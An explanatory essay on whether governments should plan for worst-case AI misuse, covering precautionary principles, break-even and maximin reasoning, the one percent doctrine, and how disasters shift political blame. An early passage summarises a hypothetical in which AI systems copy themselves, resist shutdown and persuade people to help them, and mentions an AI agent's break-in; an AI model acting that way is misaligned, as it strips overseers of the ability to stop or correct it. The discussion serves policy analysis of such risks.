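# Government worst-case planning for AI misuse, and the political pressure after a major incident

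## What the dispute is about

Governments routinely prepare for disasters that may never happen, such as pandemics, floods and national power cuts. Officials, analysts and AI companies disagree about whether governments should prepare for the deliberate misuse of advanced AI in the same way, and about what that would involve. Governments must decide what to do about a harm whose probability nobody can state, but for which the public would blame them if it happened.

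The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), a review by more than 100 experts, calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their effects arrives slowly. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. The dilemma is worst for the most severe harms. Criminals already use AI-generated content for fraud and blackmail, so investigators have cases to study. For harms that depend on future abilities, analysts have to rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory.

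### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person, group or state deliberately causes with an AI system, as when a criminal gang gets a model to write malicious code for a break-in. An accident is harm that the system causes without anyone intending it, as when a model writes faulty code, an engineer installs it and a hospital's booking system fails.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot readily stop. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a study of the US government's readiness, describes a hypothetical case in which a company under competitive pressure lets a new model automate much of its AI research, and the resulting systems can copy themselves, resist shutdown and persuade people to help them. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for scenarios with no clear path to regaining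 control. On evidence up to December 2025, they judged that the AI systems of the time could not cause one. The broader definition suits emergency planning better, because an operator who cannot stop a system needs help whether or not there is a way to regain control.

Unlike an accident, misuse involves someone who chooses the target and the method, and who can change both when a defence goes up. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of an internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country. It estimates the chance of floods and other non-malicious risks over five years, but the chance of malicious ones over only two, because malicious threats can change much faster.

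Victims can find it hard to tell misuse from loss of control, because the difference is whether the people running the AI agent wanted the break-in. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out a break-in from start to finish. That description alone fitted either misuse or loss of control.

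### Frontier models and open-weight models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, from summarising a document to writing software, and this breadth also makes them useful to attackers. A model that is at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next, even though it keeps all its abilities.

A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A company that keeps the weights private and offers the model through an app or a programming interface can watch for abuse and change the model for every user at once. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run and alter it.

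Nobody can recall an open-weight model. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters many casual users, but people who have already downloaded it can keep their copies or post them elsewhere. If the developer publishes a corrected version, users don't have to switch to it. Users can also remove the safeguards, for example by training the model further on harmful examples, and they can do this on their own machines, where the developer can't see it. Because copies also cross borders, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of these models as a shared international concern. It also warns against relying on prevention alone once weights are public.

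Publication also has large benefits. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and published weights let researchers and small firms work with one without paying that. They can adapt it to a language that the large companies neglect, or keep sensitive data on their own computers. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year. If that gap holds, open-weight models that nobody can withdraw will fairly soon be able to do whatever closed frontier models can do today, both helpful and harmful. Theft could close the gap immediately, since a thief who copied a closed model's weights could remove its safeguards, as users of open-weight models can.

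### Worst cases and the precautionary principle

Emergency planners prepare for a reasonable worst-case scenario, which the UK government defines in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) as "the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes". Governments use the scenario to decide what they must be able to handle. For a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, British planners assume that half the population falls ill, though they accept that the true share could be higher or lower.

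Excluding the extremes requires at least a rough judgement of likelihood. The British planners state theirs openly, putting the pandemic in a band of 5 to 25%. They can reason from a long history of pandemics, but there is no history of catastrophic attacks with AI help, so planning for one depends more on whether it seems "plausible". Wasil and colleagues accept this. They ask that a threat be plausible, not certain, before the government plans for it, and they warn that scientists may not agree about the danger until an emergency is close. A sceptic can reply that, without a number, almost any threat could count as plausible.

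The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting under this kind of uncertainty. Under the weak form, a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse inaction, but a government can still choose what action to take and weigh its downsides. The strong form requires action until someone has shown that the activity is safe, which in practice puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.

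The weak and strong forms lead to different judgments of what several AI companies did in 2025. The companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. They added safeguards and released the models. Under the weak form this was defensible, because the companies did not treat their uncertainty as a reason to do nothing. Under the strong form they should have held the models back until they could show that the danger was absent or the safeguards were sufficient.

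### Preparing and restricting

People in this debate use "precaution" for two kinds of policy, preparing and restricting. Preparing means building the capacity to notice a harm and cope with it, through detection, response plans, stockpiles and emergency legal powers. Restricting means limiting what people may build, publish or sell, through licences, bans and export controls (legal limits on sending goods, software or technical access to foreign countries or foreign nationals).

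Most of Wasil and colleagues' recommendations to the US government are about preparation. They wanted officials to interview staff at frontier AI companies regularly. They also asked for a hotline whose operators could recognise an AI emergency, written plans with agreed triggers, and drills to test the plans. Bengio and colleagues list measures further from the AI industry, including screening orders for synthetic DNA, storing vaccines and keeping offline backups of computer systems. Many of these would be worth having even if nobody ever misused an AI model, because a vaccine stockpile can help in a natural outbreak and a backup helps against an ordinary hacker. The British government plans on this basis, preparing for consequences that many risks share. Bengio and colleagues caution that there is little concrete evidence of how well most such measures work against harms from AI.

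Restrictions take effect and impose costs earlier. A bipartisan framework in the US Senate in 2024 suggested licences for AI systems above a threshold of computing power. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in November 2026 that government should have authority to block the training or release of models, and that developers should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Companies would bear the cost of such rules whether or not the feared harm ever came, and some would bear it more easily than others.

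Some measures are both preparation and restriction. An inspector stationed inside an AI company improves detection, but the company has to give the inspector access and pay for the staff time. An emergency power is preparation until an official invokes it, when it becomes a restriction. By August 2026 US legislators had proposed a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security slow down or shut off a model during a loss of control. According to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*, the chief executive of Hugging Face wanted mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents but stopped short of supporting the bill.

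Much of the argument over worst-case planning arises because people mean different kinds of precaution. Someone who says that governments must assume the worst may want drills and vaccines, or may want a licensing system for large models. Governments need far weaker evidence to justify a drill than a ban, and an objection to licensing doesn't apply to a hotline. For open-weight models, governments have to decide on restrictions before release, because once the weights are public they can do little except prepare. With the right powers, a government can still restrict a closed model after trouble starts.

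### Focusing events and warning shots

A focusing event is a sudden, harmful, widely known event that moves a problem up the political agenda. The response may not match the damage. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a survey of such events in other industries, lists the harm from the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as too small to measure. The accident reinforced safety rules that were already tightening, and no new nuclear plant began construction in the United States for decades. The policy that follows may also have little to do with the event. Opposition to genetically modified organisms rose sharply in many European countries in the years after mad cow disease spread to people, although the disease came from feeding cattle meat-and-bone meal.

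A warning shot is an AI incident serious enough to raise concern about worse ones, but small enough to leave time to act. Such an incident may kill nobody. Some writers use the term only for a global catastrophe that makes people take even larger ones seriously, which would exclude every AI incident so far.

An incident can be both a "focusing event", which affects politics, and a "warning shot", which reveals something about dangers still to come. It can also be only one of these. A near miss known only to engineers could be a warning shot without reaching the political agenda. A catastrophe that left no time to prevent the harm people most feared would dominate the agenda but would not be a warning shot.

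### The three arguments

The dispute involves three arguments: one about what governments should do, one about what they will end up doing, and one about who benefits from the measures. A person could accept all three, because they concern different questions.

The first view is that governments should prepare for the worst plausible misuse of AI even though nobody can estimate its probability. Leaders seldom choose which crises they face, so they need plans before events force decisions on them. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025), a *Foreign Affairs* article, makes this argument about AI-driven national security crises in general.

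The second argument is a prediction that a major incident will force governments to act, whatever they decide now, because the public will blame leaders who did nothing. Jeffrey Heninger, the AI Impacts survey's main author, agrees with the part about pressure. He holds that activists use such events to win public support and that the policies that follow shape an industry for decades. The claim about blame goes further than his view.

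The third argument is that companies and governments can use precaution to hold back commercial rivals or other countries. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's council of science and technology advisers, makes this argument about companies. He calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the firms it ought to restrain. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks would rely on market pressure and product liability, under which a company pays for harm its product causes, to discipline AI companies.

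## The case for planning for the worst

Chorev and Predd build their argument on three American presidencies. George W. Bush planned to reduce the country's commitments abroad but reversed course after the September 11 attacks. Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when revolutions across the Arab world pulled the United States back in. Joe Biden wanted "stable and predictable" relations with Moscow so that the government could concentrate on China, but then Russia invaded Ukraine. Chorev and Predd argue that officials could foresee many of the forces behind these events but mostly had not planned for the hardest forms those forces might take, so they had to rework their strategies during the crisis.

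Chorev and Predd say that nobody can know how AI will develop, and they want leaders to be ready to change their plans whether they are hopeful or doubtful about the technology. Despite their article's title, they do not ask leaders to believe that the worst will happen. One weakness of the three cases as evidence is that all three crises happened. A fair test would also count equally foreseeable crises that never came, because planning for those would have taken money and attention too. How much this matters depends on how much of each the plans require.

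*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Philip Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) argues that the United States and its allies should prepare for what "the worst people in the world" might do with the most advanced models. A hostile government could design its own models for attack and train them on data that no company uses, and a state that tests only commercial products could miss that threat altogether. The paper therefore calls for governments to build their own capacity to assess such threats, and to use the assessments to guide work on countermeasures and preparedness. It takes no position on how soon artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks) will arrive, or on how dangerous it would be.

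In an interview with the Hoover Institution, the think tank that published the essay, Zelikow distinguished preparing from restricting. Asked how to stay on guard without stifling innovation, Zelikow said the group had not called for bans on research, which would probably be futile. Zelikow made a comparison with nuclear fission. Governments did not try to ban fission research, so they took on a duty to stay at the front of it and to know what an enemy could do with fission.

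The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio invokes the precautionary principle in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*. He accepts that human-level AI may be decades away, but argues that people must still "consider what is plausible and with a catastrophic potential", and be cautious even if the danger seems unlikely, because it is so large. He goes well beyond Zelikow in concluding that governments should have substantial control over the development of the most advanced systems, perhaps through a secured public-private partnership, and should work towards verifiable treaties.

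So two authors who start from the worst plausible case end up with quite different policies. Almost everyone can agree to consider a catastrophe, but whether a government should then pay for laboratories and drills, or take control of an industry, depends on how it weighs a terrible outcome against the certain burdens of acting.

### Expected value and the break-even probability

The standard way to compare options under uncertainty is by expected value. For each option, a planner multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the option with the highest total. The philosopher Lara Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, illustrates this with a student choosing between music school and law school. Success as a musician is worth 10 to the student, success as a lawyer is worth 1, and failure at either is worth 0. The chance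 of success is 10% in music and 99% in law. Music school then has an expected value of 1 and law school 0.99, so by this method the student should choose music school.

The same arithmetic gives a test for protective measures. Suppose a measure costs C each year, a catastrophic attack would cause a loss L, and the measure would avert a share r of that loss. If the chance of an attack in any year is p, the measure saves p × L × r a year on average. It pays for itself when that saving exceeds C, which happens when p is above the break-even probability:

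p* = C / (L × r)

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI attack would cost $1 trillion and that a preparedness programme would avert 20% of the loss, or $200 billion. If the programme costs $2 billion a year, its expected savings exceed its cost whenever the annual chance of an attack is above 1%. For a restriction on AI development that averts the same share but costs the economy $100 billion a year, the threshold is 50%. Few people would put the annual chance of a trillion-dollar AI attack that high, so on these figures a government could consistently fund the programme and reject the restriction.

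These thresholds depend on the assumed figures. A restriction might avert far more of the loss than a stockpile can, and if it averted 80%, its threshold would fall to 12.5%. A poorly designed programme that averts only 2% needs a 10% annual chance of an attack to justify its $2 billion. The size of the loss matters even more. If the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the $100 billion restriction is worth its cost when the annual chance is above 0.5%. People who agree on how likely an attack is can therefore still disagree about licensing AI models, because they may be imagining losses as different as a very bad year and the collapse of a civilisation.

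Benefits unrelated to AI also lower the threshold. If the $2 billion programme also saves $1.5 billion a year by limiting natural outbreaks and ordinary hacking, protection against AI misuse has to justify only the remaining $500 million, and the threshold drops to 0.25%. Once the other benefits cover the whole cost, planners would call the programme a no-regret measure, meaning that it helps in many futures and does little damage in any. Chisholm and Clarke made a similar argument in 1993, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, when they recommended "dual purpose" policies that do some good even if they fail at their main task.

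Expected-value reasoning is enough to justify much worst-case planning. A 1% annual chance of losing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $10 billion a year, which governments can easily overlook because in most years nothing happens. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) gives three reasons for taking special precautions against catastrophes. The first is that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss. The second is that politicians delay without good reason when the costs of a precaution fall now and the benefits fall much later. Both are arguments for doing expected-value reasoning properly, while the third concerns cases in which nobody has a probability to use in the calculation.

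### When nobody knows the probability

Economists call such cases Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable risk from uncertainty that can't be measured. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, defines the term as a situation in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. He thinks AI may be an example, and asks on what basis anyone could say whether the chance that it causes horrific harm within 50 years is 10% or 60%.

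Some economists deny that the problem exists. Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal one. By that reasoning, a government that funds the $2 billion programme and refuses the $100 billion restriction shows that it believes the annual chance is between 1% and 50%. Sunstein replies that an observer could also work out probabilities from the choices two pet Labradors make about cars and strangers, but the dogs still wouldn't know the odds. The reply seems right, because a number inferred from a decision can't also be evidence that the decision was sound.

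A planner can use the break-even formula without knowing p exactly, as long as they know which side of the threshold it falls on. Sunstein calls this favourable case bounded uncertainty. Suppose experts agree only that the annual chance is between 2% and 10%. The programme passes and the restriction fails wherever in that range the true value lies. If the experts can say only that the chance is between 0.1% and 5%, the restriction still fails, but the range now includes the programme's threshold, so the planner can't tell from the formula whether the programme passes. If the experts can say nothing about the chance, the planner can't use the formula to judge either the programme or the restriction.

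An old suggestion for that last situation is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. If the two possibilities are attack and no attack, the planner would assume a 50% chance of a catastrophe every year, a number that depends only on how the planner divided up the outcomes. Sunstein calls the principle "essentially arbitrary".

Maximin does not use probabilities. A planner following this rule chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This can produce strange choices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one option that yields 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another that yields 15 or 5. The planner must take the first, giving up a chance of 15 to avoid a worst outcome that is only one point lower.

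The philosopher Stephen Gardiner set out to say when the rule does make sense, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). Gardiner begins with a choice that Sunstein quotes in full. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the odds, B is plainly wiser. Gardiner explains why by adapting conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin in a theory of justice. In the summary given by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, maximin is reasonable when:

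- nobody knows the likelihoods of the outcomes, or any estimate is extremely insecure;
- the decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees them;
- the options they would reject have outcomes they cannot accept;
- the outcomes they are considering are realistic.

A catastrophic attack with AI help fairly easily meets the conditions about unknown likelihood and unacceptable outcomes. Whether it is realistic depends on evidence about what models can do for an attacker. The condition about gains, that a society cares "relatively little" about what it gives up, is much harder to meet. A government gives up little by buying vaccines and running drills, but holding back the most capable models means giving up medical research, software and economic growth, which societies clearly value.

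Defenders of worst-case planning tend to overlook that Gardiner's argument assumes the cautious option guarantees a minimum people can live with, like the slap on the wrist, and preparedness does not guarantee one. In the illustration above, a country that spends its $2 billion and then suffers the attack still loses $800 billion. A restriction strong enough to rule out the attack would provide an acceptable minimum, but people would have to give up gains they value highly. Few AI policies both prevent enough harm and sacrifice little enough to meet all of Gardiner's conditions.

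Sunstein uses a looser version, in which a planner should ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes and what society loses by avoiding it. Officials can often answer both questions roughly, even without probabilities. By this test, spending $2 billion to reduce a $1 trillion loss to $800 billion looks worthwhile, but spending $100 billion for the same reduction is not obviously worthwhile.

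Sunstein also raises the objection that the argument is trivial, since people should obviously remove a possible catastrophe when they would lose almost nothing by doing so. This objection is fair as philosophy but has less force in politics, because if Chorev and Predd are right, governments regularly fail to take easy and obvious steps before a crisis.

Even cheap measures add up, though. If the true annual chance of the attack were 0.1%, a government could expect to run its programme for 1,000 years before the attack came, and would have spent $2 trillion to save $200 billion. Sunstein also argues that a society that follows maximin for each of many possible catastrophes with unknown odds may have nothing left for dangers that are very bad but not catastrophic, and almost certain to arrive. With 100 threats like the one in the illustration, the $2 billion programmes would together cost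 $200 billion a year.

Minimax regret is one of the rules that lie between expected value and maximin. A planner works out how far each option could fall short of the best choice in hindsight, and picks the one with the smallest maximum shortfall, or regret. A government that skips the $2 billion programme has a regret of $198 billion if the attack comes, while one that buys it has a regret of $2 billion if no attack comes, so the rule favours buying it. For the $100 billion restriction, the maximum regret is $100 billion with or without it, so the rule gives a tie. When the only question is whether one attack happens, minimax regret gives the same answers as assuming a 50% chance of it, so it is open to the same charge of arbitrariness.

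Buchak's alternative keeps the probabilities but lets a planner give worse outcomes more weight than their probability alone would. One way is to square the probability of the better outcome. The music student's 10% chance of success then counts for only 1%, and law school is clearly the better choice. In the illustration, a 99% chance of a year without an attack counts for about 98%, which leaves the attack with a weight of about 2%. The $2 billion programme is then worth its cost if the annual chance of an attack is above roughly 0.5%, and the $100 billion restriction if it is above roughly 29%.

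The rules differ greatly in how much they would let a government spend. The table shows the highest annual cost each rule would justify for a measure that saves $200 billion if the attack happens. For rules that use a probability, it assumes a 1% chance of attack each year.

| Decision rule | Weight on the attack | Highest annual cost justified |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1% | $2 billion |
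| Buchak's rule, with squaring | about 2% | about $4 billion |
| Minimax regret | ignores the probability | $100 billion |
| Maximin | ignores the probability | $200 billion |

Buchak makes an ethical argument for leaning towards caution. Reasonable people differ in how much risk they accept, and someone who chooses on behalf of strangers should not expose them to a gamble that some reasonable people would refuse. Buchak applies this to climate policy and the people who will live with its effects, but it fits any government that decides for citizens it can't consult individually. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak later argued that this kind of caution is a better basis for a precautionary principle than a dislike of unknown odds. If so, a government has some reason to spend more than expected value alone would justify. In the illustration, that means about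 twice as much, while maximin would allow a hundredfold increase.

### Worst cases on both sides

The calculations so far have treated the cost of a precaution as a known amount of money. The best-known objection to precaution is that precautions can themselves have catastrophic consequences. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong form of the principle gives no guidance. Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment, so a rule against creating such risks is "literally paralyzing", because it forbids both regulation and inaction.

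A rule that keeps a capable AI model from attackers may also keep it from people who repair software or design vaccines. Rowell (2020), in *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios*, contrasts "wonders" with catastrophes and criticizes risk regulation for dwelling on bad outcomes. If AI could find cures for common cancers, it would also be a very bad outcome if a regulator prevented that, though nobody would know which patients might have lived.

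Guarding against misuse also carries political risks. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in his July 2026 essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, points out that a measure against one AI disaster can make another more likely. Fear of misuse is a reason to restrict the best models to a few trusted parties, but fear of tyranny is a reason to give the press, the courts and ordinary citizens AI as strong as the government's. Barak is especially worried about concentrated power, so he prefers narrow restrictions that address measurable risks. Bengio sees the same tension, warning that a race to build the technology before an adversary does could itself endanger democracy and make loss of control more likely.

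Defenders of precaution have several replies, but not all of them succeed. The weak form of the principle avoids paralysis but gives little guidance, since it leaves the choice of action open. Gardiner's conditions avoid paralysis by applying only where people would lose little by being careful, but that excludes most of the disputed restrictions. Buchak's reply is better because a planner who gives bad outcomes extra weight still counts the good ones, and can compare the worst case of restricting a model with the worst case of releasing it. Sunstein's objection therefore defeats the strong form as a general rule, but a government can still plan for catastrophes as long as it counts the dangers on both sides.

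This objection has least force against preparation. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein himself grants that precaution can look like sensible insurance, such as fitting a smoke alarm. An unused stockpile is usually no worse than wasteful. But some preparation carries a serious risk of its own. Zelikow and colleagues compare the work on countermeasures to vaccine research, in which scientists handle, and sometimes create, the pathogen they hope to defeat. A state laboratory that built the most dangerous AI tools to learn how to stop them would be a target for thieves, and its staff could make mistakes. Zelikow and colleagues mention the need for "suitable safeguards", but a full account of their plan would have to weigh this danger against the benefit.

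The case for restriction is strongest when a decision can't be reversed. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, proposes that when regulators don't know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is, they should give something up now to keep the option of preventing it later. Publishing a model's weights is a clear case because nobody can recall them, and waiting six months would keep the option open. The delay is valuable for what people learn during it, so a pause in which nobody tests the model or strengthens defences achieves nothing. Delay can also do irreversible harm, for instance if a patient dies before a treatment arrives or a rival country takes a lead that it then keeps. Even so, irreversibility is a reason for short, well-used delays before releasing open weights, and this reason doesn't apply to closed models.

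### How plausible is plausible enough?

Every version of the argument needs some way to rule out fanciful scenarios. Jeroen Hopster notes that philosophers have several names for this requirement. Henry Shue calls it the "anti-paranoia requirement", Gardiner asks for "realistic outcomes", and Carter and Peterson use the legal term *de minimis*, for matters too small to concern the law. They agree that there should be a minimum, but these terms don't specify where to set it.

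Gardiner recommends maximin for cases in which nobody has reliable probabilities, but also tells planners to ignore threats that are not credible. As Sunstein points out, judging whether a threat is credible takes some knowledge of the probabilities. David Resnik tries to separate plausibility from probability. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considers a threat plausible when there are good scientific arguments for it, which might rest on its coherence with what scientists already know, or on precedents and close analogies. On this view, a threat can be plausible even if it is almost certain never to happen. These criteria give officials useful questions to ask, but two honest panels could apply them to the same threat and reach opposite conclusions.

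History gives limited support to either side. Optimists may argue that AI won't bring catastrophe because earlier inventions didn't. But John Maynard Keynes thought people relied on the present as a guide to the future mainly because they had nothing better, and that the habit was "liable to collapse". Supporters of precaution have also chosen examples that have aged poorly. Gardiner offered genetically modified crops as a model case for the principle, and the philosopher Jon Elster had earlier done the same with nuclear power. Sunstein, who has some sympathy with their reasoning, says both examples now look badly out of date. The feared disasters did not happen, which doesn't prove that the caution was unreasonable at the time, but does show that careful scholars can find a worst case plausible and later look mistaken.

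People are unlikely to agree on a single threshold for plausibility, and a government may not need one. The break-even formula suggests that the standard should rise with the cost of the measure. A reasoned account of how an attack could work, with no step that experts think impossible, might be enough to justify a drill or a few analysts. For the $2 billion programme, officials should be able to explain why they think the annual chance of an attack is about 1% or higher. For a restriction that costs $100 billion a year, they need either strong evidence that an attack is likely or a good argument that the loss would be many times larger than $1 trillion. The objection about plausibility still partly holds, because someone has to make each of these judgements and may make them badly. It applies most strongly when the word "plausible" is the only justification for the most expensive measures.

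### The one percent doctrine

The United States has tried something close to the unlimited version. The journalist Ron Suskind described this in a 2006 book and read the central passage on PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*. In November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, the head of the CIA briefed Vice President Dick Cheney on a meeting in Kandahar between Osama bin Laden and Pakistani nuclear scientists. By Suskind's account, Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to "treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response". He added that the matter was not about analysis or finding a preponderance of evidence.

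This is partly right. A 1% chance of a nuclear attack on a city is an enormous expected loss, and it would justify an urgent and expensive effort to find out what the scientists had done and to stop them. A government that waited for proof would be making the mistake that Chorev and Predd describe. But treating the 1% chance as a certainty multiplies the expected loss by 100. In the illustration above, a measure worth $2 billion a year would then appear to be worth $200 billion. The table gives the same figure for maximin because that rule also makes the planner act as if the attack were bound to happen.

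The doctrine also ignored the dangers of the response itself, so Sunstein's point about risks on every side applies fully to it. In WBUR's *Behind Bush's War On Terror* (2006), Suskind argues that the doctrine guided the policies that led to the war in Iraq. This is one reporter's reconstruction, and the war had other supporters with other motives. But inspectors found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction after the invasion, while the harm and expense of the war were certain and very large.

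Suskind's most serious charge is that the doctrine separated analysis from action. In The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors*, he says it made "mere suspicion" the standard for acting. If officials will respond the same way whether a threat is 1% or 90% likely, they have little reason to find out which, or to stop when the evidence weakens.

Critics of worst-case planning for AI can fairly ask whether it would go the same way. The proposal from Zelikow and colleagues partly guards against this, because it begins with assessment and makes countermeasures depend on what the assessors find. The assessors only report the risks, and elected governments weigh them against the benefits to society and make the final decision. Bengio's proposal is more open to this criticism because he calls for research to understand the dangers better, but also for control over AI development on a scale that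 would be hard to undo if the research turned out to be reassuring.

Sunstein's 2024 article ends up more permissive of precaution than its reasoning suggests. After many pages on the drawbacks of maximin, Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the odds of a genuine catastrophe are unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and gives AI as one example. If society ends up taking too many precautions, "well, so be it." That is easy to accept when the excess is an unused stockpile, but after Iraq it is much harder to accept for measures that can themselves do great harm.

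## Why doing nothing becomes costly after a disaster

Dick Cheney set out the one percent doctrine two months after the September 11 attacks. An official who proposed it in August 2001 would probably have failed to get it adopted, although al-Qaeda was no less dangerous then. The attacks changed what officials could propose, and what they feared the public would blame them for. People who expect a major AI incident to force governments to act are counting on a similar change.

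### How a disaster opens a window

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984. He used it for disasters, powerful symbols and even a policymaker's personal experience, a range that Thomas Birkland (2018) considers too broad. Most scholars of disaster policy use Birkland's own 1997 definition, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) quote in full in *During Disaster*. Under this definition, the event must be sudden and relatively rare. It must do harm or reveal the possibility of future harm, and the harm must be one that could fall on a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public must also learn of the event at virtually the same time.

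Some very large disasters are not classic focusing events. DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 was not one, because experts had expected a pandemic and the harm built up everywhere over months. By the same reasoning, an AI-assisted attack that shut down one city's hospitals would qualify, but a steady rise in AI-assisted fraud would not, even if the fraud cost more in total.

Kingdon thought policy changes when three streams of activity come together. In the problem stream, issues compete for policymakers' attention. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, often for years before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream includes the national mood, the demands of interest groups and the party balance in government. When advocates join a problem to a proposal at a favourable political moment, they have what Kingdon called a policy window.

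Between policy windows, a policy area can stay the same for decades. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes one explanation, from Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones. They argue that a "policy monopoly" can form, in which the same arrangements control how people define an issue and who takes part in decisions about it. A disaster can break the monopoly by bringing in people who define the issue differently.

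*After Disaster*, by Birkland, compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Congress had argued for 14 years over who should pay for cleaning up oil spills and how. Then the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, television showed the damage, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. The Three Mile Island accident had less concrete results, which Birkland attributes to the accident's effects being invisible and the nuclear debate already being highly polarised.

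Most disasters draw attention for a while, but many don't change policy. DeLeo and colleagues report that windows for policy change tend to open after several similar events, and seldom after only one. Interest groups also try to shape how the public understands an event. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that some groups try to expand the issue and others try to contain it. After an AI attack, campaigners would probably talk about AI in general, and the developer about one criminal and one fault.

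### Why the disaster looks predictable afterwards

Once people know that something happened, they tend to think it was more likely than they would have said beforehand, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested this in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* with a case about a city and a river. One group read the evidence as if at an administrative hearing before any flood and decided whether the city should pay for a precaution. Other participants read parallel evidence as if at a trial after a flood and decided whether the city should have paid.

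According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023), 24% of people judging in advance wanted a precaution taken, compared with 56.9% of those judging after they knew the result. The second group included people who had been given instructions meant to reduce hindsight bias. So about three quarters of those judging in advance would have skipped the precaution, a decision that most of those judging afterwards called negligent.

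Part of the difference is reasonable, since a flood is some evidence that floods are more likely than people thought. But the mock jurors had to judge the city on what it knew at the time. Voters judging a government may behave differently from mock jurors in an invented lawsuit, since party loyalty may lead some of them to forgive it.

After a disaster, people can feel that it was bound to happen or that someone should have foreseen it. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* treats these as separate impressions that can occur without each other. People can excuse an official for a disaster that seems inevitable, but they blame one who they think should have foreseen it. This is why, as DeLeo and colleagues note, the people responsible for a problem often claim that nobody could have foreseen the disaster. That defence would be weak after an AI attack,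 because researchers have published warnings for years.

Severity adds to the blame. *Investigators are human too* (2025), a study of how people investigate safety incidents in healthcare, found that participants assigned staff more responsibility when the outcome was worse, though they did not rate the incident as more avoidable. An earlier disaster probably also makes inaction look worse. *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret* (Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues, 2002) reports four experiments on decisions that turned out badly. People thought the decision-maker would regret acting more than not acting if nothing had gone wrong before, but would regret inaction more after an earlier bad outcome. Regret isn't the same as public blame, but the result suggests that an official who did nothing before a second AI attack would face much more blame than one who did nothing before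 the first.

### A small model of blame

*The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986) argues that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about getting credit for popular ones. It attributes this to voters' "negativity bias", which makes them more sensitive to losses than to gains. Before a disaster, that bias works against precaution, because a restriction on AI models imposes losses that particular companies and users notice at once, while the attacks it prevents go unnoticed.

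A simple model shows how the balance can change. An official is deciding whether to adopt a protective measure, and does so if

q × (B − b) > c

Here q is the official's estimate of the chance of a serious incident in the coming year. B is the blame the official would face after an incident if they had done nothing, and b is the blame they would face if they had acted. The political harm to the official from acting now is c, which could come from a fight with an industry or from taking money from a popular programme. The numbers below are only illustrative, because blame has no unit of measurement.

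| Situation | q | B − b | c | Expected blame avoided | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet year | 2% | 30 | 1 | 0.6 | Wait |
| Official becomes more worried | 10% | 30 | 1 | 3 | Act |
| After a first incident | 2% | 60 | 0.5 | 1.2 | Act |
| Someone else takes most of the blame | 10% | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | Wait |

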